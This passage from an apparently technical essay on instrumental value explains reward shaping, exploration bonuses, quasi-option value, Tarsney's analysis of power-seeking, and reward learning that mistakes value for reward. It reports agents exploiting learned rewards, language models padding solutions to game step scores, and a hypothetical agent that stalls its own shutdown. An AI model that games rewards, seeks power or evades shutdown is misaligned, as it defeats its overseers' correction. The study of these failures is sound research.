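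Potentials of 3 for the key and 6 for the door would also have led the short-sighted agent to the treasure, without getting the perfect planner stuck. A stronger case for Singh and colleagues is an agent that plans all the way to the end but has a false belief it can't correct. Suppose it is sure that climbing through the window always works, when in fact it falls seven times in ten, which ends the attempt. The window is really worth 0.3 × 8.1 = 2.43, but the agent values it at 8.1 and prefers it to the key route, which is worth 7.29. Potentials can't change this preference, because they cancel on both routes. A once-only bonus of 3 for the key raises the key route to 9.99 in the agent's calculation, so it fetches the key and gets the treasure.

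Correcting the belief would be better if the designer could do it, because the bonus helps only while the belief is wrong. If somebody repairs the window so that it always works, the agent will still go for the key and will now lose 0.81 by doing so.

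## The value of information and of keeping options open

The agent with a false belief about the window would do better if it could check. Suppose it knows that three windows in ten are sound and that the rest are rotten and will certainly give way. The window route is worth 8.1 through a sound window and nothing through a rotten one, so without checking, the agent would fetch the key, for 7.29. Now suppose it can tell which kind of window this is by tapping the frame, which takes no time. It will then climb through a sound window and fetch the key otherwise, which is worth 0.3 × 8.1 + 0.7 × 7.29 = 7.53.

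The tap's *value of information* is 0.24, the amount by which it raises the value of the best plan. This value is purely instrumental, so the tap would be worth nothing if the agent would do the same thing whatever it heard. Getting the information may also lose more value than it adds. If tapping took one step, the agent would reach the treasure later on either route, the total would fall to 6.78, and the agent should go straight for the key.

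Whether the agent needs a bonus for tapping depends on how it plans. An agent that works backward from what it would do after each result calculates 7.53, which already includes the 0.24, so a bonus would count it twice. An agent that doesn't expect to act on the result calculates 7.29 with or without the tap, and a bonus of 0.24 would correct its estimate for tapping.

### Build now or wait

Economists encountered this problem in decisions about land. Suppose a town owns a meadow and can build houses on it now or wait a year. Building can't be undone. High and low demand for houses are equally likely, and the town will know by next year which it is. Houses built next year will be worth 10 if demand is high and 0 if it is low, and an untouched meadow is worth 4 either way.

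If the town waits, it will build if demand is high, for 10, and keep the meadow if demand is low, for 4, so waiting is worth 7 on average. A planner who forgets that the news is coming will value waiting at only 5, because building next year is worth 5 on average and keeping the meadow is worth 4. The planner's mistake is to average over the levels of demand before choosing an action, instead of choosing the best action for each level and then averaging. The difference of 2 between the correct value and the planner's is the *quasi-option value* of waiting.

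Building now produces the same houses, worth 5 on average, plus an extra year's rent. It is therefore worth 6 if the rent is 1 and 8 if the rent is 3.

| How the planner values waiting | Value of waiting | If building now is worth 6 | If building now is worth 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores learning | 5 | Builds (wrong) | Builds |
| Includes learning | 7 | Waits | Builds |
| Includes learning and adds 2 | 9 | Waits | Waits (wrong) |

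Adding 2 would correct the first planner's mistake, but it leads the third planner to give up houses worth 8 for a prospect worth 7.

Part of the value of waiting doesn't depend on news. If the town had to build this year or never, an untouched meadow would be worth 4. Permission to build next year raises this to 5 even if the town learns nothing. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, calls this gain of 1 the simple option value. The news then adds 2, the quasi-option value. A planner can add both gains to 4 to get 7, because each is measured from the previous figure, but adding them to 7 would count them twice.

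### A correction, not a further benefit

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher introduced quasi-option value in 1974, as did Claude Henry. OECD guidance on cost-benefit analysis defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Arrow and Fisher presented it as a correction for a planner who ignores learning, and Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, describe the correction as a tax on development. If the tax is 2 and the planner values waiting at 5 and building at 6, building is worth 4 after the tax, and the planner correctly waits. If the planner values building at 8, it is worth 6 after the tax, and the planner correctly builds. The tax therefore doesn't rule out irreversible projects, and Arrow and Fisher never said it should.

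Listing quasi-option value next to wildlife and walks as another benefit of keeping the meadow can count it twice. The economist A. M. Freeman argued that it is a result of a properly structured decision analysis, not an input. Fisher and Hanemann agreed that it isn't a separate component of benefit as long as the analyst properly accounts for learning. They added that analysts often replace an uncertain quantity with its average, which causes an error whenever a later decision could wait until more is known about that quantity.

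They disagreed with Freeman's claim that quasi-option value can be negative. He had calculated the net benefit of waiting, which is the value of waiting minus the value of building now. It can have either sign, and in the example it is 7 − 8 = −1. Quasi-option value is the value of waiting with news minus the value of waiting without it. Free news can't make waiting worse, because the town could always ignore it. *Quasi-option value* (1987), the published version of their paper, calls the positive result surprisingly robust.

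Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, shows that quasi-option value also differs from the value of information in the decision as a whole, which is the most the town should pay for the news. If building now is worth 6, the town can get 6 without a survey that reports next year and 7 by waiting for it, so it should pay at most 1 for the survey. If building now is worth 8, it should pay nothing, because it will have built before the survey arrives. The quasi-option value is 2 in both cases because it is calculated assuming that the town waits.

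Finance has another "option value", which comes from Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck. Traeger defines it as what an owner can get by building now or later, with learning, minus what the owner can get by building now or never. When building now is worth 6, this option value is 7 − 6 = 1. Mensink and Requate showed in *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent* that it contains the quasi-option value and a second part for postponement itself. Here the news is worth 2, and a year's delay without news reduces the value by 1. Adding the two option values would therefore count the news twice. Adding the Dixit-Pindyck value to the 7 wouldn't change the town's decision, since this value is positive only when waiting is already best, but it would lead a buyer to offer 8 for a meadow worth 7.

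### When only building brings the news

So far, the town learns about demand whether or not it builds. Freeman considered the case in which building is the only way to learn what development is worth. Suppose the town must build on a tenth of the meadow to learn about demand, and that values are proportional to area. Building on the whole meadow now is worth 6, and leaving it untouched and learning nothing is worth 5. Building on a tenth now and deciding about the rest next year is worth 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 7 = 6.9.

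The chance to learn is now a reason to do some building, so a standing bonus for preservation would push the town toward the wrong choice. A planner who works backward from the later decisions doesn't need a new rule, because that method already counts the value of learning.

Fisher and Hanemann accept this reasoning for cases such as oil, where a company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether a site is worth developing. They think such cases are less common, because the main uncertainty is usually about environmental damage, which researchers can study without building anything, for example by testing whether the local plants have medical uses. They add that the answer depends on how much development is needed to get the information. If the town had to build on half the meadow, the plan would be worth 6.5 instead of 6.9.

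### Exploration bonuses

Many reinforcement learning programs, like the planner who ignores learning, choose actions as if their present beliefs would never change, because planning through every possible discovery takes too much computation. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, use this to explain why designers add *exploration bonuses*, extra rewards for trying or seeing something new. The paper treats learning as a decision problem in which the state includes everything the agent has observed so far and the best policy is the best way to learn.

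In their example, a caterpillar hatches on a weed, where it gets a reward of 21 for each step it spends eating. Moving to a nearby bush reduces its reward by 5. One bush in ten gives 150 a step and the others give nothing, and the caterpillar can find out which kind this one is only by eating there. With a discount factor of 0.95, staying on the weed forever is worth 420, while going to the bush, taking a bite, and then staying or returning depending on the result is worth 600.

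A caterpillar that treats its beliefs as fixed values living on the weed at 420 and living on the bush at 280, so it stays on the weed and never finds out about the bush. Even if somebody put it on the bush, it would value a bite at 389 instead of the true 637, because it expects to return to the weed whatever it finds. (Lidayan and colleagues print 369 instead of 389, but the terms in their sum add up to 389.) A bonus for trying the bush could make up for the missing value.

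The same bonus can mislead a caterpillar whose plans already account for what it will learn. If only one bush in forty has food, going to the bush is worth 413 and staying on the weed is worth 420, so the caterpillar should stay. If it went, took one bite and came home regardless of what it found, it would get 354, so 59 of the 413 comes from being able to act on what it finds. A caterpillar that adds this 59 again values the trip at 472 and wrongly leaves the weed.

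### Which part of the value a bonus corrects

Lidayan and colleagues divide the value of the agent's situation into two parts. The *value of opportunity* is what the agent could expect from its current position if it had learned nothing since the start. The *value of information* is what it can expect now minus the value of opportunity. The two parts add up to the total, so no value is counted twice.

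Their value of information differs slightly from the one used for the meadow. A caterpillar that returns to the weed after finding an empty bush can expect 420, but before it looked, it could expect 600 from the same weed. By their definition, the information is worth −180, even though it saves the caterpillar from going to the bush again. The meadow's quasi-option value is an average that the town calculates before it hears the news, and it can't be negative.

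The division is still useful for asking what a given bonus is meant to put right.

| Bonus | Part of the value it corrects | Where it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for observations the agent predicted badly | Information | A screen that shows random pictures |
| Reward for varied actions | Information | Tasks in which random moves never get far |
| Reward for points scored | Opportunity | Races that points don't decide |
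| Penalty for surprises | Opportunity | Places that are unpredictable but safe |

The first row is known as the noisy TV problem. An agent rewarded for failing to predict what it sees may watch the random pictures forever. The pictures are always new, but nothing in them helps the agent choose better, so they have no value as information by either definition. Lidayan and colleagues reproduced this in an eight-state world, where an agent given a large enough bonus reliably learned to watch the screen and ignore the real reward.

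Their remedy is to put bonuses in potential form, with a potential that can depend on everything the agent has seen. The bonuses then cancel as in ordinary shaping, so even an agent that already counts the value of learning is not misled. For agents that learn an ordinary policy, they add two conditions: the potential must never fall, and it must have an upper limit. The potential can then rise only so far, so the bonus eventually runs out. (The proof assumes that all episodes have the same length.)

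They tested this on several tasks. In one, only one of 100 levers gave a reward. When the potential was the number of different levers tried so far, agents tried more levers than they did without a bonus and still settled on the right one. A plain bonus for varied pulls kept them switching between the right lever and others. Both results are averages over 32 runs.

Another task was Mountain Car, where a car in a valley has to back up one slope to gain enough speed to climb the other. Each step earns a reward of -1 until the car reaches the goal. With a plain bonus for distance from the bottom, the program learned to avoid the goal and keep collecting the bonus. Using the current distance as a potential removed this incentive but didn't speed up learning, possibly because the car lost potential every time it rolled back. With the greatest distance so far as the potential, the program learned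 to reach the goal sooner. The researchers ran each version ten times. They had chosen the potential to suit the task, so the result shows that a good potential exists for Mountain Car, but not how easily a designer would find one for another task.

In a third task, a program trained players for a game with ten pulls and two levers, one that won nine times in ten and one that won one time in ten. The players at first explored too much, trying both levers too often, so the researchers added a reward for staying with whichever lever won first. When the reward was in potential form, training was faster and the players still reached the best strategy. When it was a plain bonus, the players learned to stay with the first lever that won, even if it was the bad one.

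### Changing the bonus only when it matters

Potential form works less well in long games. The conversion that Forbes and others published in 2024 subtracts all the exploration bonuses at the end of an episode. To cancel a bonus given n steps earlier, the deduction must be 1 ÷ γⁿ times as large as the bonus. An episode of *Montezuma's Revenge* can last 4,500 steps, so with γ = 0.99 this factor can exceed 10¹⁹. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried the conversion on this game in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, and the agent learned to stand still and never scored.

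Their new method estimates the real reward and the exploration bonus separately, and adjusts the bonus only when the bonus would change which actions look good. Suppose the agent's usual behaviour in some state is worth 10 in real reward and 3 in bonuses, for a total of 13. Another action is worth 9 in real reward and 6 in bonuses, for a total of 15. The method cuts that action's bonus by slightly more than 2, so that the action still looks worse than the usual behaviour. If that action's bonuses had been worth 3.5, its total would have been 12.5 and the method would not have changed them. For an action that is at least as good as usual in real reward, the method raises the bonus if necessary.

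Unlike a potential, this method lets the total bonus depend on what the agent does. Forbes and colleagues prove that the best policies stay the same, provided that training never settles on a policy when a slightly different one is clearly preferable. The proof also assumes accurate value estimates, and an agent's estimates are poor for places it hasn't explored. If it wrongly estimates that a new room is worthless, the method may remove its incentive to explore it. This is a good reason to use their second version, which leaves the bonus unchanged at first and phases in the correction as the estimates improve.

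They ran most methods 20 times on *Montezuma's Revenge*, with a standard bonus for unfamiliar scenes. The second version scored higher than the plain bonus (p = 0.038), but with only one game and several versions tested, this is only modest evidence that the correction improves on leaving the bonus alone. The evidence that the new method beats fading the bonus to zero halfway through training is much stronger. All versions scored higher than the fading method, with p-values below 0.0001, and the fading method's scores dropped as the bonus disappeared.

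### Power as a means to many ends

Information, open options and power are all useful for a wide range of ends. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) examines the claim that AI agents would tend to seek power whatever they ultimately wanted. He defines power as the range of *lotteries* an agent can choose from, where a lottery gives each possible final outcome a probability. He asks which of two positions an agent would choose if we knew almost nothing about its utility function. He assumes that every outcome is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, that any pattern of preferences is possible, and that the agent prefers some outcomes to others.

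If one position offers every lottery that a second does and some more, the agent is more likely to choose the first. It isn't certain to, because it may not want the extra lotteries. The agent is certain to choose the first position if it can take any lottery available in the second and shift the probabilities slightly in every direction, because it can then do slightly better than its favorite lottery in the second.

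Tarsney applies the first result to free information. An agent that learns something can still do whatever it would have done without the information, so learning never removes a lottery from its options. With some idealisation, he makes the same argument for survival. An agent that stays alive can usually bring about the same outcome as its death would by doing nothing.

Real choices usually open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney's looser comparison, which also counts a position as more powerful if it offers a wider range of chances over *different* outcomes, helps only a little. An agent is at least as likely to choose the more powerful position in this sense, but is more likely to choose it only under a further condition. Tarsney also proves that no measure of power can both rank every pair of positions and predict which one such an agent is more likely to choose.

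Tarsney's proof uses a choice between two positions, like this one, with four possible outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one outcome and leave the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2 and leave the others at 1/6 each. An agent that values one outcome at 0 and the other three at 1 has an expected value of 1 in the first position and 5/6 in the second. An agent that values one outcome at 1 and the other three at 0 has an expected value of 1/3 in the first and 1/2 in the second. Which position gives an agent more power therefore depends on what it wants. For this reason, Tarsney expects the results to be most useful for predicting the behavior of agents with a real chance of near-absolute power, which almost any such agent would find attractive.

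None of this gives power a term of its own in the value of a plan. In Tarsney's proofs, a position is worth the expected utility of the best lottery it offers, and more power matters only if it makes that lottery better. Suppose a strong position is worth 10 to an agent, its present one is worth 7, and a failed attempt to move up is worth 0. The agent should accept up to a 30% risk of failure. If it adds 2 to the strong position "for the power", it will accept up to about 42%. (An agent that wants power for its own sake is different, since power then has terminal value and deserves an entry.)

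Being useful for many ends doesn't justify the extra 2 either. The coin that could buy a loaf or a ferry ticket was worth only its best use, and the same is true of power that an agent can use for only one of its ends. If the agent doesn't yet know what it will want, it should average the value of the power over the ends it might have. Suppose the strong position will be worth 12 if the agent turns out to want one thing and 8 if it wants another, with equal chances. The position is worth 10 now, which already includes its usefulness for both ends. Tarsney's results use a much longer list of ends, covering everything an agent might want as far as an outside observer knows, and most of these are not ends of the agent doing the planning.

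## Reward functions that mistake value for reward

Somebody chose to add the bonuses described so far, but instrumental value can also get into a reward function by accident. Few people can write down everything they want, so designers often have a program learn a reward function from people's choices. If Alice picks vegetables for the sake of her health, the program may conclude that she enjoys them.

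A *proxy reward* is a reward function that stands in for the true one, whether a designer wrote it or a program learned it. Marklund and colleagues study *conflation*, in which a proxy mixes the reward of a state with its value. In one of their examples, a small amount of conflation makes an agent do as badly as possible.

### Measuring conflation

A policy is judged by its *average reward*, the reward it earns per step in the long run. The process never ends and there is no discounting, so a plain sum of future rewards could be infinite. The best average that any policy can reach is therefore subtracted from each reward, and V(s) is the expected total of these differences from state s onward.

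A proxy r̂ conflates reward and value if there is a number β, greater than 0 and at most 1, for which every state satisfies

c · r̂(s) + k = (1 − β) · r(s) + β · V(s)

The number β is the *degree of conflation*. The proxy is the true reward when β is 0 and the value function when β is 1. The positive constant c rescales the proxy and the constant k shifts it, but neither changes which policy earns the highest average.

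### An agent that stops halfway

The example has three states: a common state with a reward of 0, a middle state with a reward of −1, and a goal with a large reward M. At each step the agent can move or stay. From the common state, a move reaches the middle state with a small probability ε and otherwise leaves the agent where it is. From the middle state, a move always reaches the goal. From the goal, the agent always returns to the common state.

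Suppose M is 20 and ε is 0.01. An agent that always moves spends 100 steps on average in the common state, then one in the middle state and one at the goal. This cycle takes 102 steps and earns −1 + 20 = 19, or about 0.19 per step, which is the best average available. The worst policy is to go to the middle state and stay there, which earns −1 per step.

Now suppose the proxy equals the true reward except in the middle state, where it is M/20, or 1.

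| | Common state | Middle state | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | −1 | 20 |
| Value, measured from the common state | 0 | 18.6 | 19.8 |
| Proxy reward | 0 | 1 | 20 |

The middle state has a high value because an agent there has already finished the long wait. The proxy includes only a little of that value. With β = 0.1, the formula gives the middle state 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 18.6 = 0.96 and the goal 19.98, so this proxy has a degree of conflation of about 0.1.

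| Policy | True reward per step | Proxy reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Complete the cycle | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Stay in the middle state | −1 | 1 |

An agent that maximizes the proxy will stay in the middle state forever. The goal's proxy reward is 20 times as high, but the agent can be at the goal for only one step in 102, while it can be in the middle state at every step.

Whether the proxy does harm depends on the length of the wait. If ε is 1/19, the cycle takes 21 steps and earns 21 in proxy reward, the same per step as staying. If ε is any larger, the agent completes the cycle and the proxy does no harm. Marklund and colleagues use ε = 1/15 in their example. With that value, the middle state would need a proxy reward above 1.25 to keep the agent there.

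### How little conflation is enough

Marklund and colleagues' first theorem is that for any minimum degree of conflation β, however small, the agent will end up averaging −1 if M is large enough and ε small enough. The proof, in the extended version of their paper, uses the conditions ε < β/3 and M > 9/β², so a β of 0.1 requires M above 900. These conditions are much stricter than necessary, since M = 20 was enough in the example. When ε is tiny, staying in the middle state becomes the better policy once M exceeds 1/β, so conflation of 1% can be enough if the goal is worth a little over 100.

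The theorem shows that any degree of conflation is disastrous in some environment, but a small degree may not be disastrous in a given one. With M = 20 and ε = 0.01, for example, the agent still completes the cycle if the degree is 6% or less. With ε = 1/15, it still does so at degrees up to about 12%.

Marklund and colleagues point to two properties of the example that make it so sensitive:

- Some states have a high reward, but the agent can't visit them often.
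- Some states have a high value and the agent can visit them often, but their rewards are well below average.

Either of two changes would remove the problem here. Letting the agent stay at the goal would earn it 20 per step under both the true reward and the proxy. Preventing it from staying in the middle state would force it to go on to the goal and collect the 20.

They expect the same problem in many more complex environments, but they have proved it only for this one. They also admit their definition is probably too strict for real cases, because a learned reward function is unlikely to be an exact weighted average of reward and value. A looser definition would cover more cases, but the theorem would need a new proof.

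### Why people's choices reveal value

Researchers usually learn a reward function by showing people pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour and asking which they prefer. Suppose one clip of a chess game ends with white about to win and another ends with white about to lose. If you want white to win, you will prefer the first, although nobody has won in either clip.

Marklund and colleagues model such choices with a score that they call the *bootstrapped return*. For a clip that passes through states s₀, s₁ and so on up to sₙ, it is

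r(s₀) + r(s₁) + … + r(sₙ₋₁) + V(sₙ)

This is the correct total for a plan that stops early, so the person choosing makes no mistake.

The standard learning model, which Paul Christiano and colleagues popularized in 2017, assumes that people judge only what happens in the clip. Its score is the sum of the learned rewards:

r̂(s₀) + r̂(s₁) + … + r̂(sₙ)

Both models turn scores into probabilities in the same way. If the first clip scores x more than the second, the chance that a person picks it is 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ). Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. (The general formula in the paper leaves out the last state's learned reward, but the proof of the next theorem includes it. Without it, two one-step clips from the same state would always get equal scores.)

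Suppose you compare two one-step clips that both start with the agent holding the key from the treasure example. In one, it opens the door and reaches a state with a value of 9. In the other, it drops the key and returns to the start, which has a value of 7.29. The reward of the first state is the same in both clips and cancels, so your scores differ by 9 − 7.29 = 1.71, and you pick the door about 85% of the time. A program that uses the standard model can only explain this through rewards, so it infers that the open door has a reward 1.71 higher than the start, when both rewards are zero.

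Their second theorem generalizes this. Suppose a program has unlimited data from one-step comparisons of this kind, and the comparisons link all the states, directly or through other states. The learned reward function is then V plus a constant, so the degree of conflation is 1.

The third theorem applies this to the three-state example, assuming that the person's values are correct. The agent ends up with an average of −1 whenever

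M > (1 + ε + ε²) ÷ (1 − ε²)

For a small ε, M only has to be slightly above 1 to meet this condition, and the cycle isn't worth completing unless M is more than 1. With M = 20, the condition holds for every ε up to about 0.93, so complete conflation is harmful even when the wait is short.

Real clips are usually longer than one step. A longer clip has many rewards but only one final value, so the learned function mixes reward and value. Marklund and colleagues say that severe misalignment still follows, but the third theorem covers only one-step clips. How much conflation remains with longer clips, and whether it is enough to do harm, will depend on the task.

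### A ladder and a window

The main experimental evidence comes from older work on Atari games. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents on nine games with reward functions learned from comparisons of clips lasting about 1.7 seconds. Normally, they kept updating the reward function with new comparisons while the agent trained. They also took reward functions from successful runs, froze them, and used them to train new agents from scratch. In three games, the new agents learned to collect more and more of the learned reward while their real scores collapsed.

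Marklund and colleagues describe two of these agents, based on videos of their play. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent has to use a ladder on its way to a key. The learned reward was high while the agent climbed, and the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely. In *Private Eye*, the agent moved left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding, and kept collecting learned reward without catching him. Sometimes it jumped towards the suspect and missed. Marklund and colleagues consider this a separate fault, in which the agent is rewarded for almost succeeding.

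Both cases fit the two properties well. The agent can climb the ladder as often as it likes, but can finish the level only once. It is less clear that the reward functions went wrong because people anticipated what would happen next. In most of the experiments, and apparently in these, a program made the comparisons by checking which clip had scored more points in the game. Such a program doesn't anticipate anything. Ibarz and colleagues blame learned rewards that came at slightly the wrong time, which an agent could exploit. (In some versions, the program also automatically preferred clips of an expert's play to early clips of the agent, which could have given credit to steps on the way to a goal.)

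Their experiments with human annotators are better evidence for the mechanism. Annotators were told to judge only the outcome visible in a clip, but in *Pong* and *Breakout* they still prioritised hitting the ball over scoring points. As a result, it was sometimes worth it for the agent to drop the ball to get an easy hit when play restarted. Annotators also preferred clips where the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. This was meant to help, but it created what the researchers call "reward pits", where the agent kept repeating useless behaviour.

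Human judgement was sometimes harmful, but in *Beamrider* it led to higher scores than the program's comparisons, probably because people rewarded useful steps. Ibarz and colleagues found that the agent kept exploiting the reward function only when they stopped updating it. While annotators were still comparing clips, they could mark down a new trick as soon as it became common. That works if the trick is visible in short clips and does little damage before someone notices it.

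### Two hypothetical cases

Marklund and colleagues imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder. In exposure therapy, a patient faces a thought that triggers a compulsion, such as washing their hands, and resists the compulsion for a minute, then for longer and longer periods. A reward function learned from professionals' choices between transcripts would probably reward each short period of resistance, because these are steps towards a cure. But a cured patient leaves, and the AI then gets no more reward from them. It could collect more by asking for one-minute periods of resistance for ever.

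They expect a responsible provider to notice and fix this, but the agent might then find another intermediate step to repeat. The case also depends on how the provider sets up training. For example, if the next patient arrives as soon as one is cured, the agent loses much less reward by curing people quickly.

The second case concerns an agent whose user wants it to shut down. The steps towards shutdown are valuable to the user, so a proxy that conflates value with reward would reward them. The agent could then keep taking those steps without ever finishing, because shutting down would end its reward. This differs from the usual worry, which is that an agent will resist shutdown because staying on is a means to almost any end. Nobody has reported either case in a real system, and both arguments assume that the learned reward function would conflate value with reward in this way.

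### Mistaking advantage for reward

People may instead judge each step by its advantage, meaning how it compares with the best step available. Mark Ho and colleagues found in 2015 that people who teach with rewards and punishments often do this. According to *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023), if a program assumes the standard model but people choose by total advantage, the program learns the advantage function and treats it as reward.

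Treating an exactly learned advantage function as a reward function does no harm to the best policies. No action has an advantage above zero, so an agent can't gain by looping through the same states. In the three-state example, staying in the middle state has an advantage of −1 − 0.19 = −1.19 and moving on has an advantage of 0, so an agent that treats these advantages as rewards moves on.

This seems to conflict with the second theorem, because judging one-step clips from the same state by advantage or by bootstrapped return leads to the same choices. The difference is that Marklund and colleagues' program has to assign a reward to each state, so the agent earns reward for as long as it stays in a promising state. Knox and colleagues' program can assign a reward to each action in each state, so the reward for staying can be negative even when the state is promising. Clips that start in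 different states do distinguish the two ways of judging, since someone who goes by advantage gives no credit for starting near the goal.

In practice, the program learns only an approximation. Comparisons between clips of equal length show only differences in reward, so adding the same number to every learned reward explains the choices equally well. That added number can greatly change the agent's behavior when a task can end. In the treasure example, standing in the open doorway for one step has an advantage of 0.9 × 9 − 9 = −0.9, and going to the treasure has an advantage of 0. If every learned reward is 2 higher, waiting earns 1.1 per step, for a discounted total of 11 if the agent never leaves. The agent therefore waits, because going to the treasure earns only 2 and ends the episode.

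Knox and colleagues predicted that loops would determine when such errors matter. If the learned advantages around at least one loop add up to a positive total, an agent that doesn't discount will never finish. If the total is negative for every loop, the agent will finish whether or not it should. They tested this in 90 small grid worlds, using computer-generated choices, and compared treating the learned advantages as rewards with taking the action with the highest advantage in each state. The two methods performed differently in only 75 of 1,080 runs, and they correctly predicted which would do better in 73 of those.

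Knox and colleagues found that the errors shrink if the clips include steps after the end of a task, all with a reward of zero. These steps give the program a fixed point to measure from, though some bias remains. It is simpler to use the advantages directly, since adding 2 to every action's advantage doesn't change which is highest. They suggest that this is in effect how developers trained chat models such as ChatGPT. Developers trained the models to give the best reply to the current prompt, without adding up rewards over later turns. Leaving out later turns is hard to justify if the learned numbers are rewards, but correct if they are advantages.

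### Learning goals and beliefs separately

Another weakness of advantages is that they depend on what people believe. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) describes a robot that has to reach a treasure on a grid. The person judging clips of the robot has the false belief that leaving the grid on the left brings it back on the right, close to the treasure, and so prefers clips in which it moves left. A program that learns advantages from these choices and uses the advantages as rewards will reward the robot for pushing against the left wall.

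Their remedy is to assume that people choose by bootstrapped return and to learn r and V together. The program needs V to explain the choices, but the agent trains only on r. The person's mistake about the grid appears as a high V at the left edge and doesn't affect the reward for reaching the treasure.

The program can tell reward from value by comparing clips that end in the same state. Suppose that in one clip the agent waits for a step with the key and then opens the door, and in another it picks up the key and then opens the door. Both clips end in the open doorway, so V of the final state cancels. You have no reason to prefer either clip, because no state before the door has any reward, and the program can conclude that holding the key is worth no more in itself than being at the start. A program that had mistaken value for reward would expect you to prefer the first clip, because the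 value of holding the key, 8.1, is higher than the value of being at the start, 7.29.

The choice of clips therefore matters as well as the model. The program can't learn anything about r from one-step clips that start in the same state, the kind in the second theorem, even if it learns V separately, because the only reward in the score is the same for both clips.

Marklund and Van Roy prove that their method can recover a person's goals under two assumptions. First, some reward function represents what the person wants in the long run. Second, the person judges each clip by imagining how events would continue, using the same picture of the world and of the agent's behaviour for every clip. That picture can be wrong, but it must be consistent, and the person must believe that where a clip ends does not affect the long-run average reward.

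The method also works if people judge only what happens in the clip, because the program can then learn a V of zero everywhere. It can fail if people choose by advantage and have false beliefs, as the person watching the robot did.

They tested it on a 5-by-5 grid with two simulated people who wanted the robot to reach the same corner. One thought the robot could leave through a wall and come back on the other side. The two made different choices, but the program learned the same reward function from both. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1, with rewards scaled from 0 to 1. Learning was slower when the simulated people gave more weight to V, and faster when both clips in a pair ended in the same state.

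The simulated people chose exactly as the model assumes, so the test shows that the method can separate goals from beliefs, but not that it will do so with real people. Someone who watches a clip may change their beliefs about the world as a result, which the model doesn't allow for. They may also care about something the clip doesn't show.

Whether an error of 0.1 is acceptable depends on the task. On this grid it may not matter much, because the robot can stay at its goal once it gets there. But in the three-state example, the proxy raised the middle state's reward from −1 to 1, a change of less than a tenth of the range from −1 to 20, and the agent never reached the goal again.

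## Step-by-step rewards for language models

Developers who train a language model to solve problems in writing can cause the same problem the agent had in the middle state if they reward the steps toward an answer too much. Usually people want only the answer. A program can check it and give the model 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, an *outcome reward*. But a long solution with a wrong answer gets 0 whether the mistake came in the first line or the last, so the model learns little about what to change. Some developers therefore train a second model, a *process reward model*, to score every step.

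### Two kinds of score

A step's score can measure the chance that the solution will end in a right answer if the model continues from there. This chance is a value, like the 8.1 for holding the key. The score can instead measure whether the step itself is correct, which is not a value because "7 × 8 = 56" is correct even in a solution that is unlikely to reach the right answer.

Adding up scores of the first kind is double counting in the strict sense. Suppose the chance of success is 0.5 after the first step, 0.7 after the second and 0.9 after the third, and the answer is right. The three scores and the reward of 1 for the answer add up to 3.1, although there is only one right answer. If the scores are accurate, each one equals, on average, the chance of success at the start, so a solution with three scored steps counts the answer four times, as the faulty sum did with the treasure.

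The second kind of score doesn't predict the answer, so adding these scores together doesn't count the answer again. But their sum rewards every correct step, like the bonus for every pickup of the key.

With either kind, a longer solution can receive a higher total reward. Three steps that score 0.9 each total 2.7, while five steps that score 0.8 each total 4, even though the answer is no better and every step is worse. A larger reward for the answer only raises the number of steps needed to outweigh it. If a right answer adds 5, three steps at 0.9 with a right answer total 7.7, but ten steps at 0.8 with a wrong answer total 8.

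### Models that learned to pad

In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) found that this happens in practice. They trained a small open model, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, on maths problems, always rewarding right answers and sometimes adding a second reward. They then tested it on MATH, a standard set of competition problems.

| Second reward | Accuracy on MATH (%) |
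|---|---|
| No training at all | 24.90 |
| None | 30.58 |
| Predicted correctness of the whole solution | 30.57 |
| Step scores, added up | 11.16 |
| Step scores with Clip | 30.30 |
| Step scores with Delta | 30.68 |
| Step scores with Clip and Delta | 31.44 |

Adding up the step scores made the model much worse than it had been before training. The 11.16 comes from the first of five passes through the training data, because accuracy got worse after that. The model's solutions grew longer, until it was writing steps of a single word or an emoji. In one solution, to a question about the tenth term of a sequence, the first five steps scored between 0.93 and 0.98. Later steps such as "ready" and "nothing" scored 0.12 and 0.13, but there were so many steps that the total reached 146.42.

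The scores in this experiment were close to values. To label a step for training the scorer, Gao and colleagues had a language model continue the solution from that step eight times, and labeled the step correct if any continuation reached the right answer. A step from which 30% of continuations succeed is therefore labeled correct 94% of the time. Repeating an earlier step hardly changes the chance of success, so even an accurate scorer of this kind would reward each repetition.

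The reward in the third row of the table also counts the answer twice, once as a prediction of whether it is right and once as a fact, and this did no harm. Gao and colleagues suggest that the prediction adds nothing when the program already checks whether the answer is right. The prediction is also added only once per solution, so the model can't get more reward from it by writing a longer solution.

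Averaging the step scores instead of summing them correctly ranks the solution with three steps at 0.9 above the one with five at 0.8, but a model can still raise its average by repeating a high-scoring step. Suppose a solution's steps score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, an average of 0.88. If the model writes the last line three more times, and each copy scores 0.95, the average rises to 0.92. Gao and colleagues tested possible fixes on solutions they had padded themselves, and found that both averaging and a penalty for each step could favour a solution that repeats its last sentence.

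Their *Clip* rule subtracts a threshold from each score and replaces any positive result with zero. With a threshold of 0.85, three steps at 0.9 earn nothing and five steps at 0.8 earn −0.25. No step can earn more than zero, so padding can't pay. (The rule still leaves a reason to write few steps, since a step that doesn't exist can't lose anything.)

### Adding up the Delta rewards

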